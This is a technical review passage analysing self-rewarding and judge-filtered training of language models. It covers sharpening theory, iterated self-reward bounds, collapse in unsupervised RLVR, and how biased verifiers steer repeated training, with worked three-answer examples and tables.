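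The three answers show how this can happen even while the average improves. Suppose the judge passes only B, the wrong but pleasing answer. Filtering removes C, which raises the mean true reward from 0.90 to 1.00, so by the usual standard the training has helped. But filtering also removes A, the only correct answer. In the next round every answer is B, so the gap is zero and there are no differing answers left to compare. One human comparison of A with B could have exposed the judge's mistake, but only while the model was still producing A.

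## A model rewarded for its own most likely answers

In the simplest self-training loop, the model writes two answers to a prompt, and the training program treats the one with the higher probability under the model as better. The loop uses no rubric or second model, and by the data processing inequality the model can't learn anything new about what people want. Yet this training often makes models better at mathematics, and the setup is so simple that theorists have proved quite a lot about it.

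### From searching for an answer to simply giving it

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They use the word for any process that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, meaning a score computed from the model alone. The self-reward could be a grade that the model gives when prompted, but their theorems use the logarithm of the answer's probability,

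$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before sharpening. A fully sharpened model always gives $y^*(x)$, the answer with the highest probability under the base model. In effect this is the model's favorite answer.

A model needs training to give its own most likely answer because it writes one word at a time, and the most likely first word may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose an answer starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.4. "Yes" has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. "No" always leads to the same sentence, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut, takes the most likely word at every step, so it starts with "Yes" and misses the most likely answer. Finding the most likely complete answer is NP-hard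 in the worst case, so no known method always does it efficiently, but computing the probability of a finished answer is easy.

Best-of-N sampling works around this by generating N answers to every question and keeping the most likely one. Sharpening by training does the extra computation once, in advance, so that the trained model gives the most likely answer on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues call this amortization and analyze two ways of doing it.

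The supervised method samples N answers to each of $n$ prompts, keeps the likeliest answer to each prompt, and fine-tunes the model on the results. The RLHF-style method samples only two answers per prompt. It treats the log-probability as the reward and keeps the usual KL penalty with strength $\beta$. Putting that reward into the standard solution for penalized training gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

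With $\beta = 1$, training squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. As $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the model's most likely answer.

Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is certain to find a model's most likely answer once that answer has a probability above one half. In the "Yes" and "No" example, training would only have to raise that probability from 0.4 to just over 0.5.

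### How many samples sharpening needs

A model can't learn to give an answer that never turns up in its samples. To measure this difficulty, Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

For a single prompt, the fraction is the average number of samples it takes for the favorite to appear. If the favorite has a probability of 0.01, it takes 100 samples on average, and 459 for a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The coefficient measures coverage of the model's favorite answers rather than of good answers, so a model can have a good (low) coefficient because it is confident about something false.

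Their lower bound applies to any method that learns about the base model only by sampling answers and looking up their probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of prompts on which the trained model may fail to give the favorite a probability above one half, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of models that training can choose between. Then there are cases in which the total number of sampled answers $m$ must be at least of order

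$$m \gtrsim \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, \log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2\,\big(1 + \log(C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

Halving the permitted share of failures therefore takes nearly four times as many samples. The supervised method achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It needs roughly $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ samples for each of $\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon$ prompts, or $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ in total. The proof assumes that the class $\Pi$ includes a model that reproduces the best-of-N answers exactly. Deciding when to stop sampling for each prompt, instead of drawing a fixed number of samples, reduces the $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$.

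The guarantee for the RLHF-style method has the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ factor but adds two conditions. First, no model in the class may give its favored answers much more probability than the base model does, since samples from the base model provide little information about such answers. Second, the base model's most likely answer must be more likely than every other answer by a clear margin. Reinforcement learning needs this margin because it gains almost nothing from moving probability between two answers with nearly equal rewards, whereas best-of-N sampling picks the likelier of two answers however close they are. The number of samples the RLHF-style method needs grows with the inverse square of the margin.

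Reinforcement learning can explore, and Huang and colleagues analyze a version that samples from the model as it trains and adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. In the bound for this version, a measure of the model class's complexity replaces the coverage coefficient. For a simple class in which $d$ numbers describe each answer, exploration needs a number of samples polynomial in $d$, while the supervised method can need exponentially many. Huang and colleagues admit that the example is artificial, because anyone who could read the parameters of such a model could sharpen it by scaling them up. Still, it shows that the lower bound depends on there being no useful structure to exploit.

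### Whether likelier answers are better

These theorems don't establish whether a model's most likely answer is good. Huang and colleagues tested that separately, with seven models and six sets of questions covering mathematics, logic and college science. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every model on every set. The results against greedy decoding were more mixed, though every model improved on at least one set and every set had at least one model that improved. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

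More samples sometimes made results worse. One cause was a weak base model, whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. The other was a bias toward short answers, because every extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 lost accuracy because its likeliest answers skipped the working. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or taking the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains. Almost every model produced a correct answer to most questions at least once in 50 attempts, so there was still much room for improvement.

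They then used the supervised method to train two of the models on their own most likely answers. The percentages below compare each trained model's accuracy with that of the original model under greedy decoding.

| Model | Questions | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1.8% |
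| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% (± 5.6) |

So a model that gives only one answer does keep some of the benefit of sampling 50. The figures probably overstate that benefit a little. Huang and colleagues chose these models and tasks because best-of-N sampling had worked well on them, and they reported the best checkpoint of each run. Mistral-7B lost accuracy at first and spent about 90% of its training steps recovering.

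### Many rounds of self-reward

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory to a model that repeats the process on itself. The paper presents its theorem as an explanation for the success of self-rewarding models such as the one Yuan and colleagues built. However, that model graded its answers against written criteria, whereas the theorem always uses log-probability as the reward.

In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes $n$ pairs of answers. The reward of each answer is $r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. The next model minimizes a squared-loss version of DPO, with $\pi_t$ as the reference:

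$$\mathcal{L}_t(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left[\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right]^2.$$

Ordinary DPO uses only which answer in a pair was preferred. This loss also uses by how much, and trains the new model so that its implicit rewards for the two answers differ by exactly as much as the old model's log-probabilities. A model that achieves this for every pair gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$, as in a single round of sharpening. The new model then generates and scores the next set of pairs.

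The analysis follows a quantity called the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the current model's favorite. This is the coverage coefficient again, recomputed in every round. It equals 1 for a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and it is large for a model that spreads its probability widely.

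The paper first proves that one round may not be enough. Call a prompt a failure if the new model gives its own favorite a probability of one half or less. In the hardest cases, whatever algorithm the developer uses, the share of failures after one round is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

If $\kappa_0 = 100$ and $\log|\Pi| = 10$, then with 100,000 samples the model still fails on roughly 10% of prompts. The failure rate is much higher for long answers. If every word of a 100-word answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and $\kappa_0$ is correspondingly large.

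The main theorem covers $T$ rounds and makes three assumptions. Realizability means that the class of models contains the ideal solution to the training problem. Minimum confidence means that in every round, including the start, and for every prompt, the model gives its favorite a probability of at least some $c > 0$. The margin assumption means that the log-probability of the favorite always exceeds that of its closest rival by at least $\gamma > 0$. The penalty must also be weak, with $\beta$ no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Then, apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favorite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of order

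$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} \;+\; \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\right].$$

Because of the margin $\gamma$, any probability the new model puts on an answer other than the favorite lowers its expected self-reward by at least $\gamma$ times that probability. A model close to the best possible self-reward must therefore give the favorite nearly all the probability on most prompts. After learning from $n$ pairs, the model falls short of the best possible self-reward by an amount of order $\sqrt{\kappa_{t-1}/n}$, plus a small term from the penalty.

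The next step links one round to the following one. Fewer failures mean a lower condition number, and a lower condition number makes the next round easier. Because the shortfall grows only with the square root of $\kappa$, the process settles down. The proof gives

$$\kappa_T \le U + q^{T}(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}},$$

where $U$ is the level at which it settles. With 10,000 samples per round and $c = 0.01$, each round cuts the excess by a factor of about 11. This is the contraction behind the paper's main claim, that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

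### What the extra rounds are worth

The definitions weaken that claim. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the starting model's, $1/\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)$ is at most $1/c$ for every prompt, and so is its average, $\kappa_0$. The second term in the brackets is therefore no larger than the first, even when $T = 1$. Infinitely many rounds would remove the second term and at best halve the bound.

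The paper also gives a formula for how many rounds it takes to make the starting model irrelevant, $T \gtrsim \log(c\kappa_0)/\log(1+\sqrt{nc})$. Because $c\kappa_0$ is at most 1, the numerator is zero or negative, so the formula never requires any rounds. The starting model also continues to affect the bound, because its least confident prompt caps $c$, which stays in the bound however long the loop runs.

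The theorem for many rounds guarantees an error of order $1/\sqrt{nc}$, which is at least as large as the $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$ that the paper proves unavoidable in the worst case after one round. So in terms of sample size and starting confidence, the theorem doesn't show that many rounds do better than one, though they may well do so in practice. Defining $c$ over only the later rounds would allow a real improvement, but then the theorem would assume some of the confidence it's supposed to explain.

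The bound also depends on $\gamma$, which becomes tiny when two long answers have almost the same probability, as they can when they differ only by a comma. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and the 1-in-38,000 confidence of the 100-word answer, and ignoring the hidden factors, the bound drops below 100% only with more than about 15 million pairs per round, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained M2 on 3,964 pairs.

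### A favorite answer and a preferred answer

A larger problem is that no human preference appears in the theorem. The favorite in the final bound is whichever answer the final model assigns the highest probability, so a model that answered every prompt with the same insult would satisfy the bound. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes the early rounds as aligning the model internally, not fitting an outside preference, and the later rounds as efficient learning, but the later rounds have no outside preference to learn from either.

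In the three-answer example, A is correct, B is wrong but pleasing, and C is poor, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, each exact update squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The table compares the original starting model, which favors B, with one that favors A.

| Updates | A, B, C when B starts ahead | Mean true reward | A, B, C when A starts ahead | Mean true reward | $\kappa$ in both cases |
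|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.11, 0.66, 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 1.84 | 1.16 |

The condition number improves identically in both cases, although one model is converging on the correct answer and the other is becoming less likely to give it. When B starts ahead, the mean true reward dips and then climbs towards 1.00 as A and C disappear. Filtering with a judge that passes only B leads to the same result. The weak penalty in the theorem would make A and C disappear sooner. With 10,000 samples, $\beta$ would be around 0.01, and a single exact update would raise the probabilities to the power of 101, making B almost certain.

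The effect of rewarding a model for its most likely answers therefore depends heavily on what made them likely. Before any preference training, a likely answer is mostly one that resembles common text. After preference training, an answer's log-probability also includes the reward from that training, divided by $\beta$, so rewarding the model for its own log-probability partly rewards what it learned from human judgement.

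One update with the true reward changed the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, which put A, the correct answer, narrowly ahead. If the model now sharpens itself once, A rises to 0.53 and the mean true reward rises from 1.38 to about 1.51. This step strengthens the effect of the old human judgement without adding any new judgement. It does so clumsily, because squaring the probabilities also amplifies the original model's lean towards B. Using the original reward with half the penalty would have raised A to 0.73.

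### Loops that ran for longer

Most experiments with longer loops have used mathematics, logic puzzles or code, where researchers can use an answer key to check whether the model is really improving. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about preferences about things like tone or tact, where people disagree and there is no answer key.

The most optimistic account comes from Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. They treat self-improvement like a physical system running down a store of energy. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about a single answer it writes, measured as the negative log-probability. Let $U_v$ be its uncertainty about the answer it selects from several attempts, after discarding those it grades poorly. The gap $G = U_s - U_v$ drives both:

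$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a\,k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -b\,k\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad a > b.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ set how quickly writing and selecting improve, $k$ is a constant, and $G_\infty$ is the gap left over at the end. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap closes exponentially, at rate $k(a-b)$. Uncertainty about a single answer levels off at

$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{a}{a-b}\,\big(G(0) - G_\infty\big).$$

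If selection never improves ($b = 0$) and the gap closes completely, the model's ordinary answers end up exactly as certain as its selected answers were at the start. If selection improves half as fast as writing, the total gain is twice the initial gap. In both cases, the starting gap and the two rates determine a ceiling on the gain.

Over ten rounds with Phi-4-mini, the fitted curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty, and accuracy on the competition problems used for training rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The good fit for uncertainty is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because the training directly minimizes $U_v$, and training losses often flatten out in this way. Sun and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes the curves without deriving them from how the network learns.

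Under Sun and colleagues' equations, outside answers should raise the ceiling on performance, and their timing should matter little. The researchers tested this by replacing some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Final accuracy on the competition problems rose by a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B, and the timing of the answers changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. On school mathematics, where self-training alone took both models close to 90%, the outside answers gave one model no gain and lowered the other's accuracy by 0.8 points.

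In a larger set of experiments, reported in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that models improved and then got worse. A curve that can only approach a ceiling can't represent this. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a correct final answer.) They replaced the answer key with signals from the model itself. One signal rewards solutions that reach the most common final answer among several attempts. Each exact update multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. He and colleagues prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, right or wrong, provided that the majority stays the same and every update makes some progress, though the model may still reach that answer by different routes.

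The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority-vote answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They adjusted the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of attempts for five different self-rewards, but these changes mostly just delayed the decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

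The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict again. Majority voting degraded more slowly, since padding or shortening an answer doesn't change its vote. Self-reward is likely to cause similar problems in open-ended writing, where the decline would be harder to notice without human readers.

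He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of the answer it already favored. Of the three answers that changed, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Training on problems where the rewarded solutions were mostly wrong still corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Becoming more certain seems to help wherever the model already leans toward the right answer, including on questions it hasn't trained on.

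The size of the training set also mattered. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The smaller runs moved the model much less from its starting point, which is probably why they did little damage. This makes self-reward more plausible for brief training on a narrow task than for long, general training.

Collapse can also happen without a self-reward. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write code using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, with rewards from a program that ran the code and marked it right or wrong. The share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This result comes from a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several random seeds and with a 3-billion-parameter model.

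The marks came from the program rather than the model, so the model overrating its own answers can't explain the fall. Exact optimization of the program's reward would never have lowered that reward, so the failure must lie in the training process. The convergence theorems leave this process out by assuming that each update finds the best available model. Lin attributes the fall to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns and overwriting broader coding ability. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and in a chain of three runs it made recovery harder, apparently because each new run used the damaged model as its reference. Stopping near the peak worked better. Training restarted from the checkpoint at step 50 ended at 81% correct, while a restart from step 150 ended at zero.

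*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also describes an "always-yes collapse", in which a model trained to both write and check answers approves nearly everything. Such a model is often overconfident when judging the answers it is most likely to write. Because the same parameters control writing and checking, an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the checks more lenient. Log-probability rewards have a similar weakness, because each round makes the model more confident in the answers it will reward next.

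Small models may not be able to check their work well enough to begin with. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each model wrote several solutions and checked each one repeatedly, and the researchers kept only the solutions with fairly consistent verdicts. They paired a solution marked correct with one marked incorrect for DPO. In a second version, the model revised a solution marked incorrect, and the researchers paired the original with a revision marked correct. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved at each model's best consistency threshold.

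| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Self-checked pairs | Revised pairs | Pairs labeled with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With other thresholds, self-checked pairs made the smallest model worse, in one case cutting its score to 5.6%. It often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when it revised its work. The largest model barely needed the answer key, at least on these puzzles. But size alone may not be enough, because the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to assess their own solutions without a known answer.

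Repeating the process helped the 4-billion-parameter model only a little. Its best scores after one, two and three rounds were 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%, and the last gain is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. A final round with the answer key then raised the score to about 53%. Self-checking had left the model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts largely unchanged, which suggests that the model had become more likely to give solutions it could already find, as sharpening predicts.

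*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports a similar limit even with a perfect checker. The model trained on small programs that an exact interpreter had verified, and it improved from round to round. But its success rate stayed below what the original model could reach with many attempts.

Qi and colleagues also tried a broader set of prompts, including proofs and science questions whose answers a program couldn't check. After training on its own judgments of these, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on competition mathematics and 2.9 on word problems involving tables, but lost 0.2 on school mathematics. They suspect that the model couldn't tell a plausible but flawed solution from a sound one. They had no answer key for the training prompts, so they couldn't tell whether the results came from this or from the change of subject.

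## Pairs filtered or ranked by a fixed judge

Freezing the judge's parameters stops its standards from drifting as the student trains, but it also leaves the judge's mistakes uncorrected, so the same ones affect the student's training in every round.

Suppose a judge scores the three answers from earlier as 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. It correctly ranks C, the poor answer, last, but it ranks B, which is pleasing but wrong, above A, which is correct. Each row below is one exact update with $\beta = 1$, starting from the policy that the previous update produced.

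| Updates | A, B, C | Judge's mean score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.12, 0.81, 0.07 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.94, 0.01 | 1.93 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| Limit | 0, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The first update raises the true reward because B takes most of its new probability from C. After that, C has little probability left, so B takes mostly from A, and the true reward falls while the judge's score keeps rising. Running $k$ updates with $\beta = 1$ gives the same policy as one update with $\beta = 1/k$, so repeated training against a fixed judge has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With this judge, the true reward peaks at about 1.06, when $\beta \approx 0.83$.

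Whether the judge helps also depends on the student. A student already updated once with the true reward would start at 1.38, and one update with this judge would lower that to 1.26.

### Retraining towards the judge's center

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove that the same rise and cap occur in linear regression. The true relationship is

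$$y = x^\top \theta^\star + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\theta^\star$ is a list of $p$ unknown numbers and $\xi$ is noise. The first model estimates $\theta^\star$ from a small set of real data by least squares. It then generates synthetic values of $y$, a verifier throws some of them out, and the next model fits only the survivors. The cycle then repeats with the new model as the generator.

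The verifier's knowledge takes the form of a ball around a center $\theta_c$,

$$B_r(\theta_c) = \{\theta : \|\theta - \theta_c\| \le r\},$$

which contains the true $\theta^\star$. The verifier never reveals the center or the radius. It only accepts a data point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is its allowance for noise. Its bias is the distance $\Delta = \|\theta^\star - \theta_c\|$ between its center and the truth. The radius $r$ sets its selectivity, since a smaller ball means that fewer points pass.

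Yi and colleagues choose the synthetic inputs so that the problem splits into $p$ separate directions. After one round, the mean squared error of the new estimate is, apart from a small remainder and with high probability,

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\theta^1)}{\sigma^2} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\frac{m_{2,j}}{n_1} + m_{1,j}^2 + \frac{m_{2,j}^2 + m_{1,j}m_{3,j}}{\mu_j^2}\right),$$

compared with $\sum_j 1/\mu_j^2$ for the original estimate. Here $\mu_j^2$ measures how much the real data reveal about direction $j$, and $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic points per direction. The constants $m_{1,j}$ and $m_{3,j}$ are zero if the verifier has no bias. The constant $m_{2,j}$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far filtering narrows the spread of the data.

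The first term is sampling noise, which more synthetic data can remove. The second is error from the verifier's bias. The third is mostly what remains of the original model's error, which shrinks because $m_{2,j}^2$ is below 1. Filtering therefore reduces variance but adds bias, so it helps when the original estimate was noisy enough.

The trade-off is easy to calculate when only one number is unknown. Suppose the true value is 10 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The verifier accepts values between 9.1 and 11.1, so the center of that range is 0.1 too high. Each round moves the estimate about 71% of the way to that center. With unlimited synthetic data, the mean squared error is as follows.

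| Real measurements | Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0084 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0059 | 0.0084 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 | 0.0095 | 0.0100 |

The verifier is the same in every row. With 25 real measurements, it cuts the error to a quarter of its original size, even in the long run. With 100, the first round removes 41% of the error, but later rounds undo all of that improvement. With 400, the verifier increases the error from the start, because the original estimate was already more accurate than the verifier's center.

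The paper's second theorem covers repeated rounds. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate after $k$ rounds and the verifier's center. For some constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}}.$$

The first term is the influence of the original model, which fades exponentially. The second is accumulated sampling noise, which vanishes if $n_k$, the number of accepted points per direction, grows without limit from round to round. The estimate then converges to $\theta_c$, the verifier's center, rather than to $\theta^\star$.

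In the proof, each round is a fixed map plus noise, $\hat\theta^{k+1} = T(\hat\theta^k) + \eta_{k+1}$. Filtering makes $T$ a contraction, meaning that it brings any two estimates closer together, so repeated rounds end up at the same place from any starting point. Without a filter, $T$ leaves the estimate unchanged and each round only adds noise. The filter's selectivity affects how fast the estimate gets to its endpoint, but not where that endpoint is. Even an unbiased verifier needs many rounds, because one round removes only part of the original error, however much synthetic data there is.

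### Digits and summaries

Simulations with eight unknown numbers, 100 real data points and 800 synthetic ones matched the one-round formula closely, with gains at low bias and losses at high bias. In a 60-round simulation with $\Delta = 1$, the estimate moved to the verifier's center, and did so faster when the verifier was more selective. These simulations satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they mainly check the algebra.

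The researchers then tried image generation, training a small generator on 500 real handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A second network, trained to tell real digits from synthetic ones, scored the generator's output, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. The researchers measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. Over 40 rounds, the best generator's distance fell to 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly.

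The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator learned about those images indirectly, through the verifier's decisions about which generated digits to keep. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator's performance plateaued earlier or declined. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the generator's narrow start and partly to the verifier rejecting unusual digits too often.

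For text, they fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on an eighth of the XSUM news-summarization dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles and then retrained on the eighth of its summaries that best matched the human-written ones by word overlap (ROUGE-1). Scores on test articles rose for several rounds and then leveled off, while retraining on unfiltered summaries brought no real improvement. This shows that filtering helps, but it can't confirm convergence to a biased center, because the judge used the same measure as the test. The plateau must therefore have some other cause.

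### What carries over to pairs

This filter accepts or rejects one sample at a time, so the theorems don't directly cover preference pairs. But the three-answer example shows that the main lesson still applies to pairs. The judge's standard determines where repeated training ends, while settings such as selectivity or $\beta$ determine how quickly it gets there.

Training on pairs is riskier in one respect than filtering by a window of acceptable values, where the model settles in the middle of the window. A pair records only which answer scored higher, so training keeps pushing the model towards whatever the judge ranks top. Yi and colleagues' appendix includes a case closer to this, in which the verifier sets an upper limit but no lower one and the estimate drifts downwards forever. A judge with a slight preference for longer answers could likewise increase length in every round, well past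 the point where the answers were long enough. The LLM-jp-4 recipe combines the two kinds of judgement by ranking answers and dropping any pair whose better answer scores too low.

The regression model also leaves out the loss of variety. Each new generator adds fresh noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$, whatever the filter removed, so its output never narrows to a single value. A language model trained on filtered or ranked answers gets no such added noise and can lose variety, as in the three-answer example, where both A and C disappear.

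### How accurate the judge has to be

In Yi and colleagues' model, results change smoothly with the judge's bias. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a sharp threshold in a simpler setting, where each synthetic example carries one of two labels. The generator gets a fraction $p$ of the labels wrong. The judge keeps a correct example with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. A new classifier then trains from scratch on what remains. With unlimited data, its accuracy depends on whether $p$ is above or below

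$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

Suppose the generator is wrong at rate $p$, and the judge keeps a fraction $\phi$ of correct examples and $\psi$ of wrong ones. After filtering, correct and wrong examples are in the ratio $(1-p)\phi$ to $p\psi$, and the classifier learns whichever group is larger. It becomes perfectly accurate if $p < p_\star$ and gets everything wrong if $p > p_\star$, where $p_\star$ is the error rate at which the two groups are equal. A judge that keeps 90% of correct examples and 45% of wrong ones has $p_\star = 0.67$, so the classifier becomes perfectly accurate even when the generator is wrong 60% of the time. With no filtering, $\psi = \phi$ and the threshold is one half.

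Feng and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic task, predicting the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices (five numbers that summarize what a matrix does). A transformer trained on 200,000 examples came within 1% of the right answer for 20.2% of matrices. When the researchers kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. Sharpening would not have helped here, although a good judge could have found a right answer for most of the matrices.

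They then built judges that kept every correct answer and let wrong ones through at a chosen rate, and trained new transformers on up to 10 million of the answers that passed. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect judge, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at about $p_\star = 0.65$, where the judge passes roughly half of all wrong answers.

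Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. But the generator's accuracy of 20.2% means an error rate of about 0.80, so the judge needed less accuracy than the theory implies. A likely reason is that wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so correct answers can win without being in the majority, whereas in a two-label problem all wrong answers to a question are the same.

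In a second test, on news summaries by Llama-2, the judge kept the summaries it scored as least surprising. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selections worked no better than training on random ones. A model trained on Llama-2's own selections outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues think that Llama-2 selected examples that were easy to learn from. The selection also drew on news articles that the generator hadn't trained on. Because the stronger writer was the worse judge here, they suggest estimating $p_\star$ on a small sample before training.

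The threshold becomes much easier to meet when filtering is repeated. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker and finds that everything depends on

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate},$$

which is $\phi - \psi$ in the notation above. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and if it is negative, they take over. The generator's initial error rate drops out because the gains compound. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, so correct answers pass one half after six rounds.

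*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such checkers, describes their errors as slowing training. False positives and false negatives multiply the training signal by $J$, which is 1 minus the two error rates, so a checker with a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate still provides 70% of the signal. This calculation assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. That is probably not true of preference judges, which rate some kinds of wrong answers higher than others.

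Suppose only A of the three answers is correct, and a judge accepts A 70% of the time, B 90% of the time and C never. At first the judge accepts 56% of all wrong answers, so $J$ is 0.14, and one round of filtering raises A's share from 20% to 24%. That round also removes C, so every remaining wrong answer is B and $J$ falls to −0.20. A's share drops to 19% in the next round and continues towards zero. Testing the judge on the original model's answers would not have revealed this problem.

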